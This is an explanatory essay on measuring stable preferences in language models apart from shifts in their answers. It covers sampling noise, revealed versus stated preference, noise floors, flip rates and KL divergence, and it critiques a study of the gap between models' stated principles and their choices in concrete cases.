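# Measuring stable preferences in language models apart from shifts in their answers

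## What a preference is and how a changed answer can mislead

A language model is a computer program that writes a reply to a piece of text, called the prompt. People increasingly let these programs make decisions, such as how a household should invest, which of two jobs to do first, or whose interests to put first. Anyone who delegates such a decision has reason to ask what the model prefers. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models choices and recording their answers.

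A model's choice between two options often changes when someone repeats the question, rewords it, swaps the order of the options or places it inside a different task. The change can come from chance, a badly built question, a fixed rule applied to new facts, or the lack of any settled preference, and a single changed answer is not enough to tell which.

An *answer shift* is a change in how often a model picks an option when the prompt changes. A *preference structure*, which may lie behind such a shift, is the pattern that links a model's choices across many options and settings, such as a ranking, a scale of utilities or a rule with a threshold. Two prompts are enough to measure an answer shift, but measuring a preference structure takes many. Even a very large shift can occur while the preference structure stays fixed, if the facts in the question cross a threshold.

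### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Before each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over replies, and each reply a user sees is one draw from it.

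Researchers often simplify matters with a *forced choice*, a question that permits only the listed options, usually A or B. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a very plain version with twelve models. The model saw a menu of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and had to reply with a single letter. If u_A and u_B are the scores of two letters, and the model puts next to no probability on anything else, then

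P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the draw. Suppose the score of A is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, at 2 it is 62%, and close to zero the model answers A every time. The scores are identical in all four cases, so a share of answers means little to someone who does not know the temperature.

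If a model picks A 73% of the time, two people who each ask once will get different answers 39% of the time, and ten repeats will all come out as A only about 4% of the time. A researcher can read the probabilities directly if the model's scores are available. The makers of most commercial models hide the scores, so the researcher has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, so randomness enters well before the final letter, because each word drawn affects the words that follow. Buchanan and Foster compare the one-letter reply to fast, intuitive judgement in people. A model with room to deliberate may well choose differently.

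### Stated and revealed preference

Economists studied how to infer preferences from choices long before language models existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", meaning talk of pleasure and other mental quantities. A shopper can fail his test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, in two purchases. In the first week, bread costs 1 euro and cheese 2, and she spends 8 euros on two loaves and three cheeses. Three loaves and two cheeses would have cost 7, so she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. The next week the prices swap, and she spends 8 euros on three loaves and two cheeses, although the first basket would now cost only 7. If she prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

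Sydney Afriat extended the idea in 1967 to a finite record of choices, which is the kind of data researchers actually have. He proved that some utility function fits the record if and only if the record contains no contradiction of the bread-and-cheese kind, either directly or through a chain of purchases (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). A utility function assigns a number to each basket, and it fits if the shopper always takes the highest-numbered basket she can afford. Afriat needed no assumption about what goes on in the shopper's head.

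The theorem assumes definite choices, but a language model samples its answers. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a researcher asks the model once about each pair at a temperature of 1. About 13% of the time, the answers will form a cycle in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, or the reverse, even though the underlying scores are perfectly ordered. A few cycles are therefore poor evidence against a preference structure until the researcher knows how many sampling alone would produce.

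People's choices can also differ from what they say. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) report that two-thirds of survey respondents at one company thought they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Even so, a choice is not automatically better evidence of what someone prefers. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise what someone does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They argue that a good model of decision-making should account for both behaviour and self-reports.

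For a language model, a *stated preference* is the principle or value it endorses when asked in general terms, and a *revealed preference* is the principle or value that a researcher infers from its choices in concrete scenarios. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use the terms roughly this way in *Alignment Revisited*. This usage is loose by economists' standards, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reject it in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They argue that a model that says what a driverless car should do in an imaginary emergency faces no consequence for its answer, so it has only stated another preference. In their own experiments, on 20 models ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, the model had to start on the task it picked. Their objection has force, but the looser distinction between a general principle and a concrete case is still worth measuring, as long as researchers don't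 treat answers about hypothetical scenarios as conduct.

### Two readings of the word

A preference could be only a pattern in choices, or it could be an internal state that causes those choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call these views behaviourism and mentalism, and defend mentalism.

The pattern reading has weaker and stronger versions. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses a very weak one for prompts such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30", where a preference is just the way a model spreads its probability over equally valid answers in a given context. Wang and colleagues also require a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosopher who analyses desire in terms of dispositions has to go further and check whether a system's dispositions, taken all together, are those of a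 being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. In every version the evidence consists of choices, and researchers need enough of them, over enough options and settings, for a ranking or rule to predict answers they have not yet collected.

Treating a preference as an internal state requires more evidence, because different inner workings can yield the same choice. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have weighed up both roads, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight or applied some local rule, but an observer would see the same left turn. The most direct evidence comes from changing the supposed state, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the choice changes too. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did this with seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download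 and alter. They attached a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off and let the model choose a zone. The hidden state shifted the choice in proportion to the pattern's strength, even when all the visible text was identical. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) starts from choices the models already make. It finds a direction inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicts which of two tasks the model will pick, and pushing on that direction changes the pick. These results show that an internal state can drive a choice, but not how much of a model's ordinary choosing depends on that state.

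Dietrich and List would object to tying the two readings too closely to two kinds of evidence. They point out that archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, an economist can study only choices and still hold that those choices are evidence of something else. This seems right, but it doesn't help us decide between two internal explanations that predict the same choices.

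Philosophers also dispute whether machines can have preferences at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that mentalists tend to group machines with plants and institutions, as things that have no states of mind but whose behaviour an observer can interpret as choice. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, have no such reason to exclude machines. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both main readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different physical bases. This position is convenient for measurement because it allows a researcher to say that a model has a disposition to choose X while staying neutral about what produces it.

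### Four respondents

An invented example shows how answer shifts can mislead. A train with 100 passengers is ready to leave. Ten more passengers are on a late connecting service, and each will lose an hour if the train goes without them. Four respondents say whether the train should wait or leave. The wait would be four minutes in one version of the question and eight in another.

The *rule-follower* adds up the minutes lost and picks the smaller total. The total for leaving is 10 × 60 = 600 passenger-minutes. The total for waiting is 400 in the first version and 800 in the second, so the rule-follower waits four minutes but not eight, with a threshold of six.

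The *first-option picker* takes whatever comes first on the list, and the *coin-tosser* tosses a coin.

The *switcher* has two rankings of what matters on a railway. At the passenger help desk, the order is connections, information, seats, punctuality, fuel. In the control room, it is punctuality, fuel, seats, connections, information. The switcher follows the local ranking whatever the numbers are.

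The table shows the share of answers that favour waiting. Unless the column heading gives a different setup, "wait" comes first on the list and the question arrives at the help desk.

| Respondent | 4-minute wait | 8-minute wait | 4 minutes, "leave" listed first | 4 minutes, in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| First-option picker | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
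| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switcher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If a study varied only the length of the wait, three of the four respondents would appear steady, and the one with the clearest preference would reverse its answer completely.

A model that always picks the first option appears to have stable preferences until someone swaps the options. A test for cycles can miss the problem too. If a questionnaire always lists the railway's five aims in alphabetical order, two at a time, the model's answers will form a perfectly consistent alphabetical ranking. If the order is random, its answers are no more informative about trains than coin flips. On the thin reading, one could say that the model prefers first positions, but it has no preference about waiting.

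The coin-tosser's true answer shift is zero everywhere, but a small study can show a large shift by chance. With ten answers to each version of the question, the share choosing a given option will differ between versions by 30 percentage points or more in about 26% of studies. Checking for cycles is a better test. Three tosses, one for each pair among three options, have eight possible outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so a coin produces cycles in a quarter of triples on average. Wang and colleagues measure coherence by the share of triples that are cyclic, and among the 20 models they tested, cycles were rarer in the more capable ones.

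A 50% share could also come from someone who values the two options exactly equally but must pick one. Making one option slightly better distinguishes that person from the coin-tosser. If the wait is a minute shorter, the indifferent person should start to favour waiting, while the coin-tosser will still choose it half the time.

The switcher is the hard case. Inside either setting all ten pairwise choices among the five aims fit one ranking, without a cycle. A researcher who drew half the questions from each setting and pooled the answers would find a 50% share for waiting, the coin-tosser's figure. What gives the switcher away is a comparison of the two rankings, usually by *rank correlation*. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, and for n items without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's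 two positions. The switcher's five aims each move by three places except seats, which stays put, so Σd² = 36 and ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. (Five items are few: for two unrelated random rankings of that length, the standard deviation of ρ is 0.5.)

The switcher has at least two preference structures and a regular way of moving between them. One could also credit it with a single structure over options described more fully, such as "wait, when asked in the control room". There is good precedent for this in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, which follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that a description include everything that matters to the agent. For example, nobody has a fixed preference between coffee and beer regardless of the hour and the meal. But if every difference between two occasions could enter the description, the coin-tosser would be consistent too, with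 a new preference for each toss. A fuller description is therefore justified only if it predicts new answers, as the switcher's does.

A single formula can produce two opposed sets of choices. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives anything in the future half the weight of the present, and who can make an investment that costs 4 and pays 6 one period later. In advance, both the cost and the payoff are halved, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the cost counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she doesn't make it. They write that she has "two competing sets of revealed preferences". There may be nothing more to explain on the pattern reading, but on the internal-state reading we still need to find out whether a given agent that switches has one internal mechanism or two.

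### Where the variation comes from

An answer from a real model can mix the behavior of all four respondents. It changes with some combination of sampling, the wording and order of the prompt, the task around the question, and the instrument.

Sampling error is the easiest source of variation to reduce, because it shrinks as more answers are collected. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten answers, 5 with a hundred and 1.6 with a thousand. Repeating the prompt doesn't reduce the other sources of error. If a model picks whichever option comes first, a thousand answers to the same prompt will show precisely how often it picks an option in that position, but not whether it prefers that option.

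Wording and order matter most when a preference is weak. Suppose that being listed first adds 1 to an option's score and the temperature is 1. An option that is otherwise ahead by 0.5 then wins 82% of the time when listed first and 38% when listed second. An option that is ahead by 4 wins 99% and 95% of the time. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern. Their models' ordering of investments stayed fairly stable, while the strength of preference shifted with the position of the options. These shifts showed up in choices only when the models were nearly indifferent. Wang and colleagues also observed large position biases in several models.

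A *perturbation* is a change to the prompt that should not affect a genuine preference. The standard example is swapping the options. Changing four minutes to eight is not a perturbation, because it changes the facts. Other cases take judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option reversed the guest's choice between the original two because the guest learned something about the host from the offer.

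The *deployment context* is the task the model is doing when it makes the choice, such as writing a news article or sorting applications. This is the source of variation that changes the switcher's choice.

The *instrument* is the question format and its scoring rule, and people are sensitive to it as well. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were enrolled when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Another firm set no default and told new employees to decide within 30 days. A rule of that kind gives an enrolment rate between the other two, slightly closer to the automatic one.

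## How far choices move from a stated principle

In 2025, Gu and colleagues measured the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences. They recorded how often a model favoured a principle when asked about it in general terms and how often it did so in concrete scenarios, then took the difference between the two shares. This difference is easy to calculate, which is part of the method's appeal, but harder to interpret.

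### The general and concrete questions

Each of the study's 23 general questions sets competing principles against each other. One is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. A "yes" counts as support for utilitarianism, the view that results decide what is right, and a "no" counts as support for deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when their results are good. Another is whether employees' pay should depend on how much they contribute.

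An answer might depend on the question's exact wording, so Gu and colleagues added ten paraphrases of each question and counted the answers to all 11 versions. GPT-4.1 answered yes to ten of the 11 versions of the pay question. The exception was a version about paying workers for their "individual input", which could mean effort more than results.

The 124 concrete questions never mention the principles. Each is a forced choice, and the researchers decided which option stood for which principle. In one, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else. Versions of a scenario differ in one factor at a time, such as the number of people in the car's new path, the chance of each outcome, what other people have chosen, or the gender of the person deciding. Some versions change only the wording. A doctor choosing between two treatment programmes reads in one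 version that 100 people are saved and in the other that 200 die, which is the same outcome for a group of 300.

Each prompt needs a fresh session, because answering the general question first in the same chat often biases a model toward consistent answers. The published scores cover GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but much stronger models have since followed both. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions.

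### Two ways to score a deviation

The dominant principle is the one that wins more than half of the answers. By the definition in Gu and colleagues, a *preference deviation* occurs when the dominant principle in the concrete answers differs from the one in the general answers:

argmax Pr(P) ≠ argmax Pr(P | context)

Here "argmax" picks out the principle P with the highest probability. This test gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers also measure the size of the gap. If P_A is the dominant principle in the general answers, the *absolute deviation* is

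D = |Pr(P_A | context) − Pr(P_A)|

In the paper's worked example, 9 of 11 general answers and 5 of 10 concrete answers favour paying people by contribution. The shares are 0.818 and 0.5, so D = |0.5 − 0.818| = 0.318. The yes-or-no test gives no clear result because neither principle has a majority of the concrete answers.

The two scores can also rank the same shifts in opposite order. A principle that falls from 95% of answers to 55% has an absolute deviation of 0.40 but remains dominant, while one that falls from 55% to 45% has a deviation of only 0.10 but loses its dominance. The average of D across many questions therefore doesn't show how often the model's dominant principle changed.

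### What the two models scored

The mean absolute deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models looked further apart by KL divergence, the study's other measure, at 0.697 and 0.424. The categories differed far more than the overall means did.

| Category | General questions | Concrete questions | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 4 | 24 | 0.241 | 0.423 |
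| Risk | 6 | 39 | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 5 | 23 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 23 | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 15 | 0.321 | 0.632 |

GPT-4.1's choices moved more than twice as far from the stated principle as Gemini's on questions about reciprocity, which means returning good or bad treatment in kind. On the miscellaneous questions, which cover choosing a partner, cooperation and environmental ethics, Gemini's choices moved about twice as far as GPT-4.1's.

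These contrasts rest on very few questions. In a paired t-test, which compares the two models question by question, the gap between them is not significant at the 5% level in any category. A single question can also change a category's mean substantially. GPT-4.1 scored 1.000 on one of the six risk questions, meaning its general answers all went one way and its concrete answers all went the other. Without that question, its mean for risk drops from 0.466 to 0.36.

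Gu and colleagues don't treat a high score as a fault in itself, because they think sensitivity to context may be an advantage where a model has to adapt. They add that it could undermine consistency in areas such as legal judgment. They also note that they wrote all the prompts by hand and that the prompts are limited in number and scope, so the results may not generalise. They present the method, and the demonstration that it is feasible, as their main contribution.

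### The noise floor

D is an absolute deviation, so it goes up whether chance pushes the concrete share above or below the general one. It therefore has a *noise floor*, a value it takes through sampling error alone when there is no real effect.

Suppose a model favours a principle 80% of the time in both settings, and a researcher collects 11 general answers and 5 concrete ones, which is about the average number of concrete questions per general question in the study. The true deviation is zero. The difference between the two observed shares is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of

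σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1/11 + 1/5) = 0.0465

so σ is 0.216. The absolute value of a normal variable with a mean of zero averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This gives

E[D] ≈ 0.216 × 0.798 = 0.17

An exact binomial calculation also gives 0.17, so a model with no deviation would score almost half of GPT-4.1's average.

The floor depends on how often the model truly favours the principle. It rises to 0.22 if the model does so half the time and disappears if it always does. With 11 general answers and a true rate of 0.8, adding concrete questions cannot bring the floor below about 0.10, because the general share remains uncertain. With 100 answers of each kind, the floor at that rate is 0.045.

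Some of the shifts are almost certainly real, because noise alone does not explain the overall results. If none of the 23 questions had a real shift and the rate were 0.8, the mean of D would be about 0.17, with a standard error of 0.03. Both models scored at least 0.35, which is well above the mean expected from noise even at a rate of 0.5.

Individual results are less secure. GPT-4.1's 0.203 on equality and fairness is close to what we would expect with no shift anywhere in the category. For a single question with five concrete versions and a true rate of 0.8, D must reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ten of the 23 questions pass that threshold for each model. If the true rate is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.53 and only four pass. The study's worked example is also not significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.18), which calculates how often chance would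 divide 14 favourable answers between the two groups at least as unevenly.

Subtracting 0.17 from every score to correct for noise would be a mistake, because noise adds almost nothing to a large true gap. A mean of 0.37 could come from a true gap of about 0.36 on every question, or from no gap on half of them and about 0.57 on the rest.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow in small evaluations. For example, if all five concrete answers favour the same principle, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.48 to 1.

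All these calculations treat the prompts as independent draws from a large pool of similar prompts. This is only roughly true of paraphrases, which may produce more similar answers than independent draws would. It is doubtful for scenarios designed to push the model toward different choices. The noise floor of a real study could therefore be lower or higher than 0.17, so it is safest to measure it by rerunning the same prompts and adding new ones of the same kind.

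### Flips that cancel out

Averages also have the opposite weakness, because they can miss changes that did happen. Suppose a model favours a principle in 60 of 100 dilemmas. After an edit to the text, it abandons the principle in 20 of them and adopts it in 20 others. The share is 60% both times, so D is zero, although 40 answers have changed. If b answers out of n move away from the principle and c move towards it, then

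change in share = |b − c| / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The two are equal only when all the flips go in the same direction.

Gu and colleagues take the absolute value of the shift separately for each general question, so shifts on different questions can't cancel each other. The concrete answers within a question still can. For example, a model might favour a principle in 6 of 11 general answers, then judge five disputes, each described once from each party's side. If it favours the principle in all five descriptions from one side and none from the other, the concrete share is 50% and D is only 0.045. A count per dispute would show that the model's answer flipped in all five.

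Departures can cancel out this way only when the general answers are divided. When all 11 agree, every departure goes in the same direction, and D is the share of concrete answers that contradict the principle.

The same problem arises when engineers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. A compressed model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore counts flips, answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, and treats the total as a measure of distance between two models, separate from either model's capability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits a 2021 study with an earlier flip rate, called "label loyalty".

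In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often models changed their moral verdicts after they edited or retold 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum.

 GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about equally in both directions, so an average share of blame would barely show these flips. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, and these verdicts tended to shift from blaming one person to blaming both or neither.

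Flip rates also have a noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times, and the three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1, 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, and 8.3% on average across the four models. They conclude that the effects of small edits were largely within the noise. This comparison somewhat overstates the noise, because three runs give a model's verdict more chances to vary than the single run after each edit. If a dilemma has two plausible verdicts, one extra run would differ from the majority of the first three only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs differ among themselves. GPT-4.1's noise floor is then at most about 2.6%, clearly below the 7.3% of its verdicts that flipped after small edits. The original conclusion may well hold for DeepSeek V3.

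A flip count also depends on how finely the researcher divides the answers. In the same study, 42% of the flips after changes to the story did not change whether the narrator was blamed, as when the verdict moved from "narrator at fault" to "both at fault". Someone who cares only whether the narrator did wrong would not count these as changes.

### One rule, two answers

Even a shift that remains after all these checks may come from a fixed rule with a threshold. In a self-driving car scenario, GPT-4.1 chose to swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but it stayed on course when swerving would have hit two. Gu and colleagues interpret the second answer as a move from utilitarian to deontological reasoning. When they asked the model to justify that answer, it replied that swerving would actively harm two people who were not otherwise at risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because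 the one person in the first version was not otherwise at risk either.

A single fixed rule fits both answers. Let each death that the car causes by swerving count as much as k deaths that it allows by staying on course. The car should then swerve if

pedestrians saved > k × people struck

For any k between 2.5 and 5, the car swerves if doing so would hit one person, but not if it would hit two. Under a plain count of lives (k = 1), it would swerve in both cases, and under an absolute ban on causing harm, it would never swerve.

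Under a rule like this, D depends heavily on the numbers in the scenarios, even when the model's preference structure stays the same. For example, a model with k = 3 might always endorse the sacrifice in general terms. If the researcher keeps five pedestrians and varies the number struck from one to five, the model swerves in one scenario out of five and D is 0.8. With 20 pedestrians, it swerves every time and D is zero.

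People seem to follow rules like this. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a dilemma about a war in which bombing civilians would end the fighting sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Each person saw 21 scenarios with different numbers, then the same 21 with a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight. When the only options were to sacrifice all the civilians at risk or none, more people chose the sacrifice as the number of soldiers saved per civilian went up.

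The researchers then checked for contradictions like the one in the bread-and-cheese example. Some participants switched between the two extremes and never chose a compromise. In the baseline version, 53% of these participants had no contradictions, whereas random answers would typically produce 61 contradictions. A person who gives a civilian's life the weight α and a soldier's life the weight 1 − α will switch this way when the number of soldiers saved per civilian passes α/(1 − α). This ratio is equivalent to k in the car example, so GPT-4.1's two answers would correspond to an α between 0.71 and 0.83.

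Guzmán and colleagues accept that consistent switching could also occur because a calculation outweighs an emotional ban on harm once the numbers are high enough.

Two answers from GPT-4.1 are too few to establish any rule, since coin flips would produce "swerve" followed by "stay" a quarter of the time. But the rule can be tested on other cases. With k between 2.5 and 5, it implies that the car should swerve into one person to save ten but not into three to save five. The study also includes a version in which swerving has a 50% chance of hitting two people. This averages to one person, so a model that applies the rule to average outcomes should swerve. If GPT-4.1 makes these choices reliably, its two original answers look like one preference applied to different facts.

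Psychologists have long used thresholds to explain why people's words and actions differ, with mixed success. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that hotels and restaurants across the United States had served a Chinese couple almost without exception, although nearly all of those that replied to a later letter said they would not accept Chinese guests. Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that a moderate prejudice could produce both responses without inconsistency, because refusing by letter is easier than refusing someone at the door. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, describe a later experiment that contradicts this explanation. Some participants agreed to donate to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but declined when the money was real. Campbell's account implies that these participants should have had lukewarm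 attitudes to donating, but their attitudes were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times. More recent work ranking 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty gives Campbell's idea some support.

### Whether the two questions concern the same preference

Absolute deviation compares answers to two different questions that the researchers chose to link. Some of the links in Gu and colleagues are weak. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner, so the answer is a belief about what people do. In the matching scenario, the model takes the part of Peter or Kate and picks between someone of average looks who earns $90,000 and someone very attractive who earns $70,000. Believing that most people put looks first is consistent with choosing the higher earner oneself.

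The pay question has a similar problem. The general version asks how employers should set pay. The concrete version describes a colleague who contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and asks whether he does so because performance is hard to measure or because he wants to maximise his own pay. GPT-4.1 chose the selfish reason for the colleague and the flattering one when it played the underperformer itself. This is a double standard about motives, but neither answer commits the model to a view about fair pay.

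In another pair, the model answers whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". With no neutral option, the model has to pick a gender whatever its stated view on stereotypes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that forced choices merge strong preferences, indifference and uncertainty, so part of a measured gap may come from the question format.

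Psychologists had a long dispute over the same issue in research on human attitudes. By the late 1960s, so many studies had found weak links between attitudes and behaviour that some psychologists were ready to give up the concept of an attitude. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that the measures of attitude often didn't match the measures of behaviour. They described both by their target, action, context and time, and found strong links only when at least the target and the action corresponded. For instance, someone's attitude to enrolling in a particular evening course next term is a much better guide to whether they will enrol than their attitude to education in general.

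Ajzen and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude measured matched the behaviour. Attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated at 0.54 with what people did, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes. General attitudes predict broad patterns of behaviour much better than single acts. In one study, attitudes to religion usually predicted any single act poorly, but they correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with a total over 100 religious behaviours. A model that endorses a principle and then departs from it in one scenario may therefore be doing what people with stable attitudes also do. Averaging over scenarios is the right response, but five scenarios are a small sample of the situations that a principle like fairness covers.

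Researchers can check that an action expresses a given value before they use it to test consistency. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence, with choices in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Two experts picked out the action that expressed a given value in a sample of 50 questions, with an average accuracy of 91.3%. The correlation between stated values and choices was still only 0.32 for ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 0.41 for 47 people. But each correlation covers just ten values, and the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.32 on ten points runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the figures give little reason to think that models are less consistent than people.

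Expert agreement that an action expresses a value doesn't guarantee that people who hold the value will choose the action. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both direct survey questions and matching forced choices. The two sets of answers had a statistically significant link for only six of the ten values, although a panel of two people and one language model had approved 296 of the 300 scenarios. The other four links may be absent, or too weak to detect with 65 people. Either way, a gap between a model's stated and revealed answers on those four values would be hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues report no comparable check on their 23 pairings.

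Some of the findings can be interpreted without a stated principle. Peter and Kate have the same looks and income, and each chooses between a more attractive candidate and a higher earner, whose looks and incomes are the same in both cases. GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive candidate as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. If this difference persists when the test is repeated, gender caused the shift in answers, whatever the general question was about. When asked to explain Kate's choice, the model cited compatibility and long-term stability and did not mention gender.

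## What KL divergence adds and what it cannot show

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have similar absolute deviations, but GPT-4.1's mean KL divergence is much higher, at 0.697 against 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context affects GPT-4.1's internal principles more than Gemini's. This doesn't follow, because both statistics are calculated from the same counts of answers. KL divergence does weight those counts differently, which is useful for some purposes.

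### Definition and a worked example

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced KL divergence in 1951. It measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all the options i. Each term compares an option's two probabilities, and options that are more probable under P count for more. The total is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

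In Gu and colleagues, P is the distribution of concrete answers and Q the distribution of general ones. Let p be the share of concrete answers that favour a principle and q the share of general answers that do. With two options, the formula becomes

D_KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the paper's worked example about pay, q = 9/11 = 0.818 and p = 5/10 = 0.5. With base-10 logarithms,

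D_KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.818) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.182) = 0.5 × (−0.214) + 0.5 × 0.439 = 0.113

The published figure is 0.111, because the researchers add 0.001 to each general share before dividing. The logarithm base affects the figure much more than this correction does. The published figure uses base 10, and the same gap is 0.26 in natural logarithms and 0.37 in base 2, so comparing KL scores from two papers requires knowing which base each one used.

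The KL score can be read as the average evidence per answer, in powers of ten, that the concrete answers do not favour the principle at the same rate as the general answers, which favoured it 81.8% of the time. If ten concrete answers split five-five, that result is about 13 times as probable if the true rate is 50% as it is if the true rate is 81.8%. The KL score is 0.113 per answer, and 10 to the power of 10 × 0.113 is roughly 13.

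Evidence of a shift builds up fastest when an answer that was nearly certain fails to appear. All four shifts in this table have an absolute deviation of 0.40, but their KL scores differ widely.

| General share | Concrete share | KL, no correction | KL, 0.001 added to general shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 59% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 60% | infinite | 0.91 |

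The top two rows show that KL is not symmetric, since a move from 50% to 90% scores less than a move from 90% to 50%. This weighting suits someone who has planned around the general answers. A firm that expects a model to apply a rule 99 times in 100 will be badly wrong if the true figure is 59, whereas a firm that expected an even split had little to plan around.

### The inference to internal principles

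The argument in Gu and colleagues has three premises, of which they state only the first two:

1. The two models have similar absolute deviations, so their visible choices shift by similar amounts.
2. GPT-4.1 has a much higher KL divergence.
3. Whatever KL divergence registers beyond absolute deviation is a change in the model's internal principles.

They conclude that GPT's "internal reasoning and preference structures appear more susceptible to contextual shifts". They reason the same way about questions on equality and fairness, where GPT-4.1 has the smaller absolute deviation but the larger KL score.

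The third premise is false. With two options and no neutral answers, p and q determine both statistics, so anyone who knows the two percentages can calculate the KL score without querying the model. A model that evaluates each case and a program that looks up stored replies will get the same KL score if they give the same answers. To find out whether a high KL score goes with larger internal changes, a researcher would have to measure those changes, as *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) does when it compares internal signals in several models with how much their choices vary. Gu and colleagues say that internal mechanisms are "beyond the scope of this paper".

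The extra weight in a KL score depends on how one-sided the general answers were, so GPT-4.1's higher score may mean only that more of its departures started from near-unanimous general answers. This explanation remains possible even if the conclusion uses "internal" loosely, to mean only the principle that best explains the model's choices.

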